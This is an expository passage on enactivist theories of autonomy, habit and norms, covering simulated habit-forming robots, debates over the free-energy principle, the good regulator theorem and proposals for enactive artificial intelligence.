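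3. Once a node is 10 time units old, it influences the motors. It makes them change as they changed when the controller recorded it, and it also draws the robot towards the recorded state. This attraction acts only at right angles to the recorded direction of change, as the formula in Egbert and Barandiaran's *Corrigendum* (2015) makes clear, so it doesn't interfere with the first influence.
4. The controller averages the influence of all the nodes, giving more importance to those that are close or heavy.

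A node gains weight only while *d* is above 0.1, which requires the robot to be within about 0.05 of the recorded state. If the robot is always either exactly at the node or far from it, it must spend a tenth of its time at the node to keep the weight from falling. A node that the robot never revisits has about 54 per cent of a new node's influence after 400 time units, 15 per cent after 1,000 and 1 per cent after 2,000.

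In the first experiment, the robot moved along a line with a light on it. For 20 time units, a separate controller made it swing back and forth on one side of the light. When the new controller took over, the robot continued to swing at about the same speed and distance from the light, and it returned to this pattern after Egbert and Barandiaran moved it. Twenty time units is too short for weights to have much effect, so the experiment shows that the robot could repeat a pattern, but not yet that the pattern maintained itself.

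The second robot had two wheels and two light sensors and moved about a plane. Egbert and Barandiaran trained it for 100 time units to approach the light directly, approach it with a wiggle, or avoid it. They then let it act freely, moving it to a random place every 50 time units. It kept doing roughly what it had learned for longer than its nodes could have remained effective without reinforcement. The behaviour the nodes produced kept returning the robot to states that strengthened those nodes.

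In the third experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They gave it 5,000 nodes from random walks through its possible states, then started it repeatedly from random positions. It fell into a few repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one, it circled the light along a square path with rounded corners. In a separate run with a different random start, the robot moved in tight loops that slowly took it nearer the light, until it reached unfamiliar states and other nodes took over. Patterns can also affect one another. For instance, a robot that always avoids the light can't form habits that need bright light.

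The model shows that such a loop is possible, but its precariousness comes partly from the programmers, who set the rate at which unused nodes lose weight. Egbert and Barandiaran also say that the model has no thermodynamics, and they call its habits dissipative only in the sense that its dynamics are irreversible.

### Establishing a norm and following it

In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) distinguish between establishing a norm and following it, both of which a system with its own norms must do. They credit the distinction to Canguilhem. A system establishes a norm when its own processes determine what it needs, and follows the norm when its behaviour helps to meet that need.

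They illustrate this with a simulated protocell. *A* is the concentration of the molecules that make up its metabolism, *F* is the concentration of food, and

d*A*/d*t* = −0.075*A*³ + 0.5*FA*² − *A*.

If *F* stays at 1.4, *A* settles at 7.57 when it starts above 1.76 and falls to 0 when it starts below. If *F* stays below about 1.1, *A* falls to 0 wherever it starts. The protocell's viability limit of 1.76 follows from the reactions, not from anyone's choice.

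Barandiaran and Egbert call a living protocell's condition precarious if it will die unless the food supply changes. Di Paolo and Thompson use the term more broadly, to cover a thriving cell as well. For each condition that is precarious in the narrower sense, Barandiaran and Egbert ask what constant increase in *F* would be just enough to save the protocell. A protocell with little food but plenty of *A* has time to recover, so it needs only a small increase, while one that is short of both needs a large one. They call the full set of these required increases the normative field, which allows for degrees of better and worse before the protocell dies.

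Behaviour follows the norm if it tends to change *F* in the direction the field requires. In one simulation, a protocell that could swim followed the norm in its last moments by heading towards food, but it was too slow and died. Another broke the norm twice by straying away from food, and survived.

Barandiaran and Egbert add that the norm consists of facts about what would happen to the protocell under different conditions. It isn't a mechanism and has no causal effect. Their protocell follows the norm "blindly", because it responds to changes in *F* but not to the state of its own metabolism. They suggest that full agency may require behaviour that also depends on *A*.

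The distinction can apply to the robot's habits if *A* is a node's weight and *F* is the time the robot spends near that node. A habit is in danger if the robot revisits its states too rarely, and one could calculate how much more often it would have to return. In that sense, the habit establishes a norm. The robot's attraction towards familiar states often brings it back, so its behaviour can also follow the norm.

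But it does so no more strongly as the habit fades. The controller averages the influence of the nodes, so a habit with no competitors attracts the robot just as strongly when all its nodes have faded equally as when they are new. If another habit competes with it, the faded habit has less influence, just when it needs more. A hungry animal, by contrast, usually looks harder for food.

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applies the 2009 definition of agency to a model of this kind. He argues that some structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals that can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that benefit their own viability. He compares this adaptation with the two kinds of bacterial chemotaxis. Under the 2014 rules, the adaptation seems closer to the metabolism-independent kind, because the robot's corrections depend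 on its current state and not on whether the habit is weakening.

### Ruts, tics and wrong notes

Egbert and Barandiaran compare a habit to a path through grass, and the path itself almost meets the definition of a habit. Walkers keep the grass short, the short grass attracts walkers, and the path disappears if they stop coming. But nothing seems to have gone wrong for the path when the grass grows back, so habits face the same objection as flames and hurricanes. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether one habit is enough for autonomy or whether autonomy requires a community of habits that regulate one another.

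A tic shows why the second option is attractive. A person with a tic often feels an urge, makes the movement and feels relief, which may help keep the tic going. The tic might therefore count as a habit, but most people would be glad to lose it, and little else in their lives depends on it. If norms come from the network, the tic sets no norm for the person, and it can even count as a fault when it interferes with her other activities.

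Compulsions raise a similar problem, although they may not be unusually strong habits. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* tested the hypothesis that patients with the disorder would come to perform a practised sequence of movements automatically sooner than other people, but found that they were slower to do so.

The network can also help to explain how a habit can fail rather than lapse. A pianist's habit lapses if she forgets a piece after ten years without practising it. If she plays one wrong note, she has made a mistake, but it doesn't threaten the habit. If she practises the wrong note every day, she will develop a different habit that maintains itself just as well. The need to keep the habit going therefore doesn't determine which note is right.

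The musician's other schemes sometimes set the standard by which a fingering is wrong. The fingering may leave her hand unable to reach the next chord, and so fail by the standard of the passage as a whole. But if she can still reach the chord, the note may be wrong only because the composer wrote a different one. Sensorimotor autonomy explains the first mistake better than the second.

### When a habit conflicts with survival

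Habits can also work against the body's needs. Egbert and Barandiaran describe a standard contrast in neuroscience between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. For example, a rat that has learned a route to water may keep taking it when it is short of salt, even though another route leads to saltier water. They note that recent findings suggest the two are less separate in the brain than researchers used to think.

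The rat should take the other route by the norm of its metabolism, but the familiar one by the norm of its habit. The enactive account contains no rule for choosing between these norms. The rat's death would end all its habits, while losing one habit wouldn't kill it. This shows that the habits depend on the body, but not that metabolism should take priority. A theatre company depends on its building in the same way, and it doesn't follow that preserving the building should always come before putting on plays.

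The 2009 definition defines an agent relative to a particular system and a particular coupling, so it can be used to identify the agent in such cases. When a smoker lights a cigarette, the act helps maintain a network of habits that includes the coffee and the break with colleagues. The network may therefore count as an agent with respect to smoking, but the organism doesn't, because smoking does nothing to maintain its metabolism. Surprisingly, one person can then contain two systems, only one of which acts when she smokes.

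Viewing habits as a network helps explain why a smoker wants to quit. Damage to her lungs doesn't itself violate a norm of the network, but smoking may conflict with other parts of it, such as running or playing with her children, and she can try to resolve that conflict. Quitting doesn't always make the network more coherent, though, because a long-standing addiction, unlike a fairly isolated tic, can be connected to nearly everything a person does. If coherence were the only standard, smoking would become less wrong the more it took over her life.

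Addiction is also an impure example of a habit, because nicotine acts on the brain and stopping causes withdrawal. Smokers get some relief from cigarettes with almost no nicotine, which suggests that the routine matters too. But a smoker's persistence doesn't by itself show that exercising a habit creates a norm.

### Whether habits need a living body

A habit needs something to carry it out, which in every natural case is a living body. It is harder to say whether the body also makes the habit matter. When a stroke takes away a person's ability to walk, the loss is bad for her because so much of what she does depends on walking, but it would be odd to call it bad for the walking itself.

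Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has habits but no body that could die. If someone holds it in place until its nodes fade, a self-maintaining pattern ends. If self-maintenance is enough for norms, this is bad by the pattern's own norms. Anyone who finds that implausible must think that the norms of a person's habits also depend on something else, such as her metabolism or feelings.

The goggle studies can't settle whether habits can be a source of norms on their own, because every participant was alive and had reasons for wanting to see and move normally. But the studies do show that a person can do better or worse in ways that metabolism doesn't specify. Habits can explain what many of those ways are, even if they can do this only in a creature that can already do well or badly.

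### Norms between people

Some patterns maintain themselves between people. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, then both to the other, and keep doing this although each is trying to get past. Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo use the term "participatory sense-making" for cases where people's attempts to make sense of a situation become coordinated in an interaction that takes on some autonomy. According to McGann, such interactions let people have intentions and skills that they can't have alone. De Jaegher and Froese nevertheless deny that the interaction becomes an agent, because people don't normally think of interactions as having a perspective.

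Norms can also come from customs, which last longer than encounters in corridors. People in a lift keep a certain distance from one another without thinking about it. Rietveld uses cases like this to argue that skilled people respond to the norms of a shared practice. He calls one form of this response "directed discontent". For example, an architect looking at a model of a building may feel not only that something is wrong with a door, but that it should be higher.

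Like a habit, a custom persists because people follow it and fades when they stop. But people also learn a custom from others, who may correct or avoid anyone who breaks it. A newcomer who stands too close to others in a lift may be following the habits he grew up with perfectly well. He is making a mistake only by the standard of the people around him, so the norm is imposed on him until he makes their practice part of his own way of behaving.

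## Whether the free-energy principle captures precariousness and adaptivity

The neuroscientist Karl Friston first presented the free-energy principle as a theory of how the brain works. In the 2010s he extended it to organisms, and then to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings for a while. According to the principle, one can describe every such system as if it were minimising a quantity that Friston calls free energy. Some researchers think the same mathematics applies to cells, habits and customs, which all persist because of what they do. If it captures what enactivists mean by precariousness and adaptivity, they would gain a large set of mathematical tools, but they might lose their claim that living things differ in kind from everything else.

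### Surprise and free energy

An organism occupies only a few of the states that its matter could be in. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, gives the example of a body temperature of 45 degrees, which would probably kill a person. Hardly anyone has this temperature, so its probability *p* is close to zero. The surprise of a state is a technical term for −ln *p*, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and doesn't imply that anyone feels surprised. A state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

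The principle concerns the surprise of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system. An organism generally can't work this out, because it would have to add up all the ways in which the world could have produced what it senses. Free energy gets round the problem by means of a guess. Let *s* be the sensory state, η a possible state of the surroundings, and *q*(η) the probability that the guess assigns to η. The variational free energy is

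*F* = Σ *q*(η) ln [*q*(η) / *p*(*s*, η)] = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*,

where the sum runs over all the possible states of the surroundings, and *p*(*s*, η) is the probability that *s* and η occur together. *D* measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities given *s*. It can't be less than zero, so free energy can't be less than surprise. An organism that keeps its free energy low therefore keeps its surprise low too.

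Suppose an organism has one sensor, which registers either sugar or no sugar, and its surroundings are either rich or poor in food. The four combinations have these probabilities:

| Surroundings | Sensor registers sugar | Sensor registers no sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Poor | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If the sensor registers no sugar, the surprise is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. Before sensing anything, the organism's best guess was a 75 per cent chance of rich surroundings. If it sticks to this guess, its free energy is

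0.75 ln (0.75/0.15) + 0.25 ln (0.25/0.15) = 1.33.

But the two kinds of surroundings are now equally likely, so the guess should be 50 per cent. Changing it lowers free energy to 1.20, the lowest any guess can achieve. To lower it further, the organism has to change what it senses. If it moves to a place where the sensor registers sugar, its surprise drops to −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and its free energy can drop to the same level. Friston treats the change of guess as perception and the move as action, and calls the combination active inference.

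### Blankets, steady states and preferences

To apply the free-energy principle, a modeller has to say which variables belong to the organism. She divides all the variables into internal states, external states and a Markov blanket between the two. The blanket consists of sensory states and of active states, through which the inside affects the surroundings. It separates inside from outside only statistically. Once she knows the blanket states, learning the external states adds no information about the internal ones.

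She also needs the probabilities. In the best-known version of the principle, they come from a non-equilibrium steady state. A system in such a state keeps changing and needs a supply of energy, but the probability of finding it in any particular condition stays the same. Suppose the organism with a store of fuel, which uses 1 unit a minute, takes in 0.8 units a minute until its store falls to 4, then 1.2 until the store rises to 6, and keeps repeating this cycle. The store is always rising or falling, but the chance of finding it between 4 and 4.5 at a random moment is one in four, whether today or next week.

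These probabilities also define the organism's preferences, because the states it usually occupies count as the ones it prefers. Active inference deals with the future by using expected free energy, which roughly measures how far the likely results of a course of action are from the preferred states and how much uncertainty they would leave. When the store is at 4, another five minutes at the low intake would lower it to 3, while five minutes at the high intake would raise it to 5. The organism prefers a store between 4 and 6, so the high intake has the lower expected free energy.

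### The case for merging the two approaches

Staying within expected states looks much like staying viable, because living organisms are rarely outside their viability set and the states outside it therefore have high surprise. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, explain that the range of probable states can even describe a phenotype, since humans and fish stay intact in quite different conditions.

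Choosing actions by their expected free energy looks like adaptivity. An organism that compares where its options lead and picks one that keeps it among its preferred states seems to distinguish between tendencies and counteract the dangerous ones. Michael Kirchhoff argued in 2018 that the free-energy principle includes adaptivity from the start, whereas enactivists had to add it to autopoiesis.

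Closure and precariousness also seem to have counterparts in the free-energy principle. Bogotá reports that van Es and Kirchhoff give each process in a closed network its own Markov blanket and put another around the whole network. The network would tend to disperse unless it kept minimising free energy, which resembles precariousness.

Proponents of the free-energy principle disagree about how much follows from it. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path* (2022), found over two dozen articles that connect the principle with autopoiesis or enaction. According to their survey, Ramstead and colleagues think that Markov blankets provide a statistical formulation of operational closure and that the principle absorbs the older theory. Korbak holds that it subsumes autopoiesis. Wiese and Friston also derive autopoiesis from the persistence of a steady state, and hope to reconcile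 enactivism with theories of mental representation that enactivists usually reject. Kirchhoff and Froese instead argued in 2017 that the principle applies to too many things to explain life or mind by itself, and proposed to narrow it by adding autonomy, adaptivity and sense-making.

Merging the enactive account with the free-energy principle would also have practical benefits. The enactive definitions are hard to apply to a real organism, while the principle comes with established methods for building models and fitting them to data. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that these methods can be useful in particular cases, but they object to the principle as a general account of life and mind.

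### Boundaries that organisms make

Friston took autopoiesis to mean keeping one's structure intact. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that a crystal keeps its structure intact without producing itself, and that a dog's structure changes as it grows and ages.

Similarly, they argue that a cell produces its membrane, whereas a Markov blanket is there because the modeller assumes it. The mathematics doesn't require the internal states to produce the blanket, or the blanket to decay without them. Its location can also seem arbitrary. Kirchhoff and colleagues modelled two pendulums connected by a beam and treated the beam as the blanket. As Bogotá recounts, Vicente Raja and colleagues asked why the atoms on the surface of each pendulum wouldn't serve as well.

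Di Paolo and colleagues add that many influences reach the inside of an organism without mediation. Heat warms a lizard's brain, radiation damages cells, and small rings of DNA called plasmids pass from one bacterium to another. The processes that keep an organism distinct also don't all happen at its edge, since some bacteria have an immune system that acts on viruses already inside them.

A modeller can count the heat and radiation that reach the lizard's skin as sensory states, so that they no longer bypass the blanket, but "sensory" then doesn't have much to do with sensing. A plasmid is harder to accommodate because it moves from the external states to the internal ones. Friston has acknowledged a similar difficulty with systems whose matter is in constant flux, and assumes for simplicity that the blanket is well defined over a suitable period.

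The chemotaxis of *E. coli* poses another problem for the principle. Martin Biehl and colleagues, whom Di Paolo and colleagues cite, point out that the principle combines two conditions, neither of which implies the other. Influences between inside and outside must pass through the blanket, and the inside and outside must be statistically independent given the blanket. In *E. coli*, sugar affects the methyl tags through the receptors' binding sites, so binding may meet the first condition. But the tags also reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, so even someone who knows how much sugar is bound now could learn a little more about the surroundings from them. The cell may therefore fail the second condition because it has a memory.

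Bogotá replies that both sides have mistaken the blanket for a physical boundary, when it exists only in a model. On this view, a scientist should first identify the closed network in the enactive way and then draw the blanket to match. She can then describe the organism as if it made inferences, though it is literally making sense of its surroundings. This reply concedes most of the objection, which still applies to any version of the principle that equates blankets with operational closure. A version that uses blankets only as a modelling device avoids the objection, but it relies on enactivism to supply the boundary and only helps to describe what happens on either side of it.

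### Steady states, development and death

Di Paolo and colleagues regard the conflict over steady states as more serious, and call it an incompatibility that neither side could remove without giving up a basic assumption. In a steady state, the probabilities of a system's states never change. But a child who learns to walk acquires new ways of moving, and a caterpillar becomes a butterfly with a different body and different needs. These changes alter which states are possible for the organism, not just which one it is in. They argue that even a single adaptive act conflicts with a steady state, because it changes the organism's parameters or constraints.

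This last step goes too far. The organism that switches its intake when its store reaches 4 or 6 is adaptive, because it registers its decline and counteracts it. Yet the distribution of its store does not change over time. A modeller who treats the intake as a variable instead of a parameter can describe the whole cycle as one steady state. The principle is therefore compatible with regulation that repeats itself, but is harder to reconcile with development.

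The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a whole life cycle might minimise free energy, so that metamorphosis would be a transition within a larger steady state. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that such transitions would have to follow a fixed statistical pattern, which might be true of someone who alternates between familiar routines but not of someone learning to drive. Wiese and Friston treat the steady state as an idealisation that holds over some period of observation. Di Paolo and colleagues compare this with a theory that assumes the Earth is flat because it often looks flat, which nobody could use to work out when the assumption fails.

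The idealisation matters especially for precariousness. Suppose an organism has a 1 per cent chance of dying each day. Its chance of being alive is 37 per cent after 100 days and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000, so the only steady state it approaches is death. A modeller can get a different steady state by considering only the time when the organism is alive, but she then assumes its survival, which precariousness makes uncertain. She can tell from her probabilities which states a surviving organism occupies, but not whether its processes would run down without one another.

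In 2022, after this debate had begun, Friston and colleagues published a version of the principle that assigns probabilities to paths, or whole courses of change, instead of states. This version doesn't need a steady state. It allows for what they call "Red Queen" dynamics, in which a system keeps changing but ends up in the same place. Bogotá thinks this version answers the objection about development, which Di Paolo and colleagues had aimed only at the state-based version.

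Paths do suit organisms better than states. A large python can go for weeks between meals, so swallowing is rare and has high surprise as a state. But a path on which the snake fasts, eats and fasts again is expected. However, the modeller must specify beforehand the variables that a path runs through. Di Paolo and colleagues had already made this point about an earlier proposal to relax the steady state, because they expect development to introduce new variables. Learning to drive also seems poorly described as ending up in the same place.

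Bogotá suggests that one could instead keep the steady state but treat it as a goal that the organism approaches without reaching. The goal would then include favourable conditions inside the organism and around it. This raises the question of what makes the goal good. Someone who has had severe asthma since childhood is often short of breath, so breathlessness has low surprise by the statistics of her own life. It has higher surprise by the statistics of her species, but that standard comes from other people's bodies. On the enactive account, breathlessness is bad for her because it leaves her less able to keep herself going, however common it is.

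### Being informed by the world and being changed by it

Another objection is that an organism's surroundings do more than provide evidence for its guesses. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that drinking a glass of water quenches thirst, which is different from receiving useful information. Potters learn what counts as well-prepared clay by working with it, so the clay helps set the standard they follow. Di Paolo and colleagues also say that weightlessness makes a cosmonaut's body less dense without informing it that it should change. This example is less convincing, because bone cells detect how much load they carry.

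They call this a challenge rather than an incompatibility, because much depends on how one defines "internal" and "external". The objection applies mainly to theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, such as Anil Seth's. It is weaker against Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, who apply the principle to the whole organism in its situation and interpret its "model" as a set of skills.

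The formula for free energy is the same whether a sensory state is a signal or a mouthful of water, so it covers both without distinguishing between them. An enactivist needs that distinction because an organism must have water to survive but doesn't need much information about it.

### Pebbles, pendulums and a power grid

Friston's argument covers any random system that has a Markov blanket and reaches a steady state, so it seems to attribute inference to far too many things. Critics cite candle flames and pairs of synchronised pendulum clocks, whose behaviour physicists can explain more simply. Van Es and Kirchhoff discuss the problem as the "pebble challenge", since a pebble also stays within certain bounds and remains distinct from its surroundings. Friston and Klaas Stephan argued in 2007 that a plant differs from a stone because it exchanges matter and energy with its environment, while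 the stone is largely at equilibrium. This distinguishes the plant from the pebble but not from the candle flame, which is one reason van Es and Kirchhoff want to build precarious closure into the principle.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave developed the objection in her doctoral thesis, *Every body’s gotta eat*, and later in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025). A pendulum returns to rest after a push. If having a goal just means returning to one's most probable state, the pendulum has the goal of hanging straight down. In the thesis, Nave argues that free-energy theorists must either attribute goals to almost everything or say that talk of goals is only a convenient description. Defining goals by paths instead of states doesn't seem to help, because a pendulum's path is also very predictable.

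Nave's main example is the control centre that keeps Britain's electricity network at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand, adjusts prices, and can have a Welsh power station release water from a mountain reservoir. Since it acts on predictions, it fits the description of active inference well. It also depends on its own success, because in a blackout its backup generators would eventually run out of fuel and it would stop working.

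The regulation of the grid and the supply of electricity therefore each stop without the other, so they arguably form a precarious network by the enactivists' own test. But if the power fails, the transistors and copper wires remain, and the centre can resume once the supply returns. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, break down unless its metabolism keeps replacing them. Nave concludes that operational closure among precarious processes is also too weak to define autonomy, and she prefers closure of constraints.

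Her contrast works well for active cells but is less clear for a dormant spore, whose parts also last without much upkeep. One could reply that the organism's own activity produced the spore's parts, whereas engineers built the control centre. That reply depends on how the parts came about, not on how quickly they would fall apart.

Some free-energy theorists accept that the principle covers stones as well as organisms. Bogotá quotes Ramstead and colleagues as saying that a strict division between living and non-living things would amount to bringing back a vital force. Bogotá disagrees, because adaptive autonomy can distinguish organisms without appealing to anything mysterious. A physical principle isn't faulty because it applies to everything. But a principle that applies equally to birds and stones, gravity included, can't explain why a worm is good for a bird and not for a stone.

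### Kirchhoff's objections to enactivism

Kirchhoff has criticised the merger because of problems he sees in the theory of autopoiesis. In the same 2018 paper, he argued that this theory explains organisms almost entirely by their internal processes, which makes it unsuitable for explaining how they cope with their environment. Active inference explains what happens inside an organism by reference to the world it has to deal with, so he preferred the free-energy principle as an account of how life and mind are connected.

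This is a reasonable criticism of Maturana and Varela's original theory, but enactivists have since added adaptivity, which concerns an organism's relation to its surroundings. Bogotá argues that enactivists now use the environment to help explain what the organism does, and the organism to help explain why parts of the environment matter to it.

Kirchhoff also worried that sense-making might involve content, that is, states that can be accurate or inaccurate, which he thought the free-energy principle could do without. Bogotá accepts that sense-making has content but uses the word more broadly, for how things appear to an organism as good or bad for its survival. Enactivists could answer more simply by following Thompson, who doesn't make an organism's norms depend on representations. Kirchhoff conceded that nothing in the principle explains how an organism comes to have a meaningful perspective,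 so avoiding content doesn't by itself give the principle an advantage.

### The good regulator theorem

Connecting self-regulation with having a model of the world doesn't require the free-energy principle. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". They proved this only for regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, and researchers have since built many simulated agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result by changing what "having a model" means.

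Their setting has an agent and an environment, which change in discrete steps and without chance:

1. The agent's state *x* determines its action. Its next state depends on *x* and on what it senses.
2. The environment's state *y* and the agent's action determine the next state of the environment and what the agent senses.
3. An observer chooses a good set *G*, which contains the combinations (*x*, *y*) that count as success.
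4. The agent is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *R* such that every combination in *R* leads to another combination in *R*. Once the two systems are in *R*, they stay in *G* for good.

When the agent is in state *x*, an observer can then interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) belongs to *R*.

Suppose the water in an estuary alternates between salty and fresh at each step, and a shellfish does well if it is open in salty water and closed in fresh water. The shellfish senses nothing and simply alternates between open and closed. If it starts open in salty water, it will always do well, so *R* contains "open and salty" and "closed and fresh". When the shellfish is open, the observer says it believes the water is salty. When it closes at the next step, she says it believes the water is fresh. A person who believed the water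 was salty and knew that it alternated would change her mind in the same way.

Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to every good regulator in their setting. These beliefs always change as a consistent reasoner's would, provided that the reasoner may also forget things, and they always imply that the agent's goal is currently met. Conversely, if an observer can attribute such beliefs about the actual environment to an agent, the agent is a good regulator. The good set can concern the agent's own condition, such as its body temperature, but the attributed beliefs are still about the environment. Virgo and colleagues therefore suggest a possible connection with sense-making.

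The theorem doesn't show that the agent contains a mechanism for representing anything, or that it is adaptive. The shellfish follows a timetable, like the organism that alternated between a low and a high intake of fuel regardless of how much it had stored. If the shellfish started closed in salty water, it would be wrong at every step and never correct itself. It still counts as a good regulator because the definition requires only that it succeed from at least one starting point.

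Some of the models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and works just by being there. The theorem lets an observer attribute a belief to the doorstop, but that belief never changes. They contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change as evidence comes in.

The theorem doesn't assume a steady state or a Markov blanket, and Virgo and colleagues don't know exactly how it relates to the free-energy principle. It avoids the difficulty of finding a steady state for something that will die, because it concerns only what would happen from certain starting points. But the agent and environment can affect each other only through actions and sensations, and their possible states are fixed. The enactive objections about unmediated influences and development therefore apply here too.

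For enactivists, the main limitation is that the observer chooses the good set. Virgo and colleagues suggest that this set might instead consist of the states in which the system still exists. One could perhaps try this with the glider in the Game of Life. In an otherwise empty grid, the glider survives at every step, and an observer could interpret it as believing that its surroundings are empty. The glider's own organisation would then determine the good set, but the model would be as trivial as the doorstop's, because the belief would never change and the glider could do nothing differently if the belief were false.

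## Building artificial systems with norms of their own

An engineer who gives a robot a goal can later change it, much as Virgo and colleagues' observer can change what counts as success for a doorstop. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) asked what the engineer would have to build for the goals to be the robot's own. They were writing for researchers in embodied AI, a field that grew out of Rodney Brooks's work on robots in the late 1980s. Earlier AI programs reasoned with stored descriptions of the world, but Brooks's robots largely did without them. He linked their sensors closely to their motors, so that each movement changed what they sensed next.

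### Why a body and a sensorimotor loop are not enough

Froese and Ziemke accept that purposeful behaviour needs a loop of this kind, but they deny that the loop is sufficient. They follow Jonas, who discussed a torpedo that can detect its target, move and correct its course. The torpedo exists whether or not it is running, while an organism has to keep going in order to exist. The torpedo therefore has nothing at stake in reaching the ship, and is destroyed when it does.

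Engineers have tried to give artificial systems norms of their own by adding a motivational signal. Domenico Parisi, for example, described a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke reply that the robot wants a drink only in a metaphorical sense, because an observer gives the inputs their meaning. In their view, a built-in "value system" only complicates the route from sensors to motors.

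An animal's hunger is also partly a signal that changes its behaviour, so the objection can't be to signals as such. The difference is that an animal that ignores its hunger will starve, whereas a robot that ignores its "hunger" input may come to no harm.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that things could matter to a machine as they do to people only if its program included a detailed model of a human body and human motivations, and he thought nobody could build such a model. Froese and Ziemke answer that copying a body in detail wouldn't explain why having one makes anything matter. They would rather find out which conditions the simplest organisms meet, then build a system that meets them and is simple enough to analyse.

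### Two requirements and two design principles

Froese and Ziemke propose two requirements. The first is autonomy in the enactive sense, which they call "constitutive autonomy" and consider necessary for a system to have purposes of its own. The second is adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, which sense-making requires in addition to autonomy. They don't claim that the two are sufficient for agency, and they expect later work to add more requirements.

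Each requirement leads to a design principle:

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
2. The system must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings actively, in relation to a viability constraint.

To follow the first principle, an engineer has to choose ingredients, an energy supply and surroundings in which an agent will form and maintain itself, rather than assemble the agent directly. Froese and Ziemke describe this as engineering "second-order emergence", because the agent has to emerge before its behaviour can. They call meeting this principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. Artificial evolution doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone has to specify what a candidate robot is before an evolutionary algorithm can vary a population of them and keep the best.

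The second principle is easier to follow. The engineer gives the system a way to alter its own connections, sensors or movements, and makes these changes depend on whether the system's viability is at risk. Froese and Ziemke deliberately leave open where the viability constraint comes from. A researcher can impose one to study regulation in isolation, but a system has norms of its own only if the constraint comes from the identity that the first principle requires.

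Froese and Ziemke illustrate the difference with a robot imagined by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart. The robot drives around on a table and counts as cognitive as long as it keeps moving and doesn't fall off. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. It would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot. By the enactive account, the edge of the table doesn't give the robot a norm either, because the robot does nothing to keep itself in existence. This is so even though the edge seems a less arbitrary limit, since a fall could break the robot.

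Froese and Ziemke combine the two principles in a classification of artificial systems.

| | Little interaction | Sensorimotor loop | Adaptive regulation of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exists whether or not it is active** | Expert systems | Brooks's robots | Di Paolo's robot with swapped sensors |
| **Exists only through its own activity** | Bourgine and Stewart's simulated cell | Ikegami and Suzuki's moving cell | No artificial example in 2009 |

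Froese and Ziemke also expect a practical benefit from self-producing systems. An ordinary self-regulating device protects certain variables but not the mechanism that regulates them, whereas a self-producing system maintains that mechanism too. The drawback is that such a system falls apart without energy, and they acknowledge that engineers usually want their machines to stay intact when the power runs out.

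### The homeostat and the robot with swapped sensors

In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that regulated itself by changing its own connections. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side, and the position of each magnet affected the currents that moved the others. With some settings of the connections, the magnets returned to the centre after a push, but with others they swung to the end of their range. When a magnet strayed too far, a switch changed that unit's connections to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random, and kept changing them until the magnets settled. Ashby could reverse a connection or tie two magnets together, and the machine would search for a new stable arrangement. He called this capacity ultrastability.

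The cognitive scientist David Kirsh later argued that a robot with no internal model of its situation can't tell from a failure alone what to do, because the same failure can call for different repairs. The homeostat avoids this problem by trying settings blindly, which works only in small machines. Its four units have 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations of settings. If one combination in ten is stable, the machine needs ten tries on average. But if a machine had 100 parts, each with an even chance of being right, and they all had to be right at once, it would need about 10³⁰ tries. Ashby recognised this and argued that large systems have to adapt part by part.

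The homeostat regulates itself by a standard that Ashby chose, since he decided how far a magnet could stray. The machine was not harmed when a magnet reached the end of its range. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when something disturbs it. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a cat that never stirred would starve.

In 2000, Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot with two light sensors and a small network of artificial neurons. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons' firing rates within a set range. When a neuron's firing rate left this range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during the robots' evolution. The robots began to avoid the light, their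 neurons' firing rates left the range, and their connections started to change. Some robots eventually approached the light again, much as Kohler's volunteers learned to act in their goggles.

Santos, Husbands and Froese studied a similar robot in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), swapping its sensors back and forth every 250 seconds. It had three neurons, and a neuron's connections changed only when its activity, after a fixed correction, was outside the range from −2 to 2. After the first swap, the best robot mostly turned on the spot, but after about 10,000 seconds it could approach the light with either sensor arrangement. By then its neurons stayed in range when the sensors were swapped, so it could switch between arrangements without first becoming unstable.

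Froese and Ziemke point out that the link between stable neurons and successful behaviour is largely arbitrary in robots like Di Paolo's. A robot's neurons could return to their range while the robot kept avoiding the light, and nothing would then make it change. Researchers can make this less likely but can't rule it out. A bacterium that stopped taking in food couldn't remain stable in this way for long.

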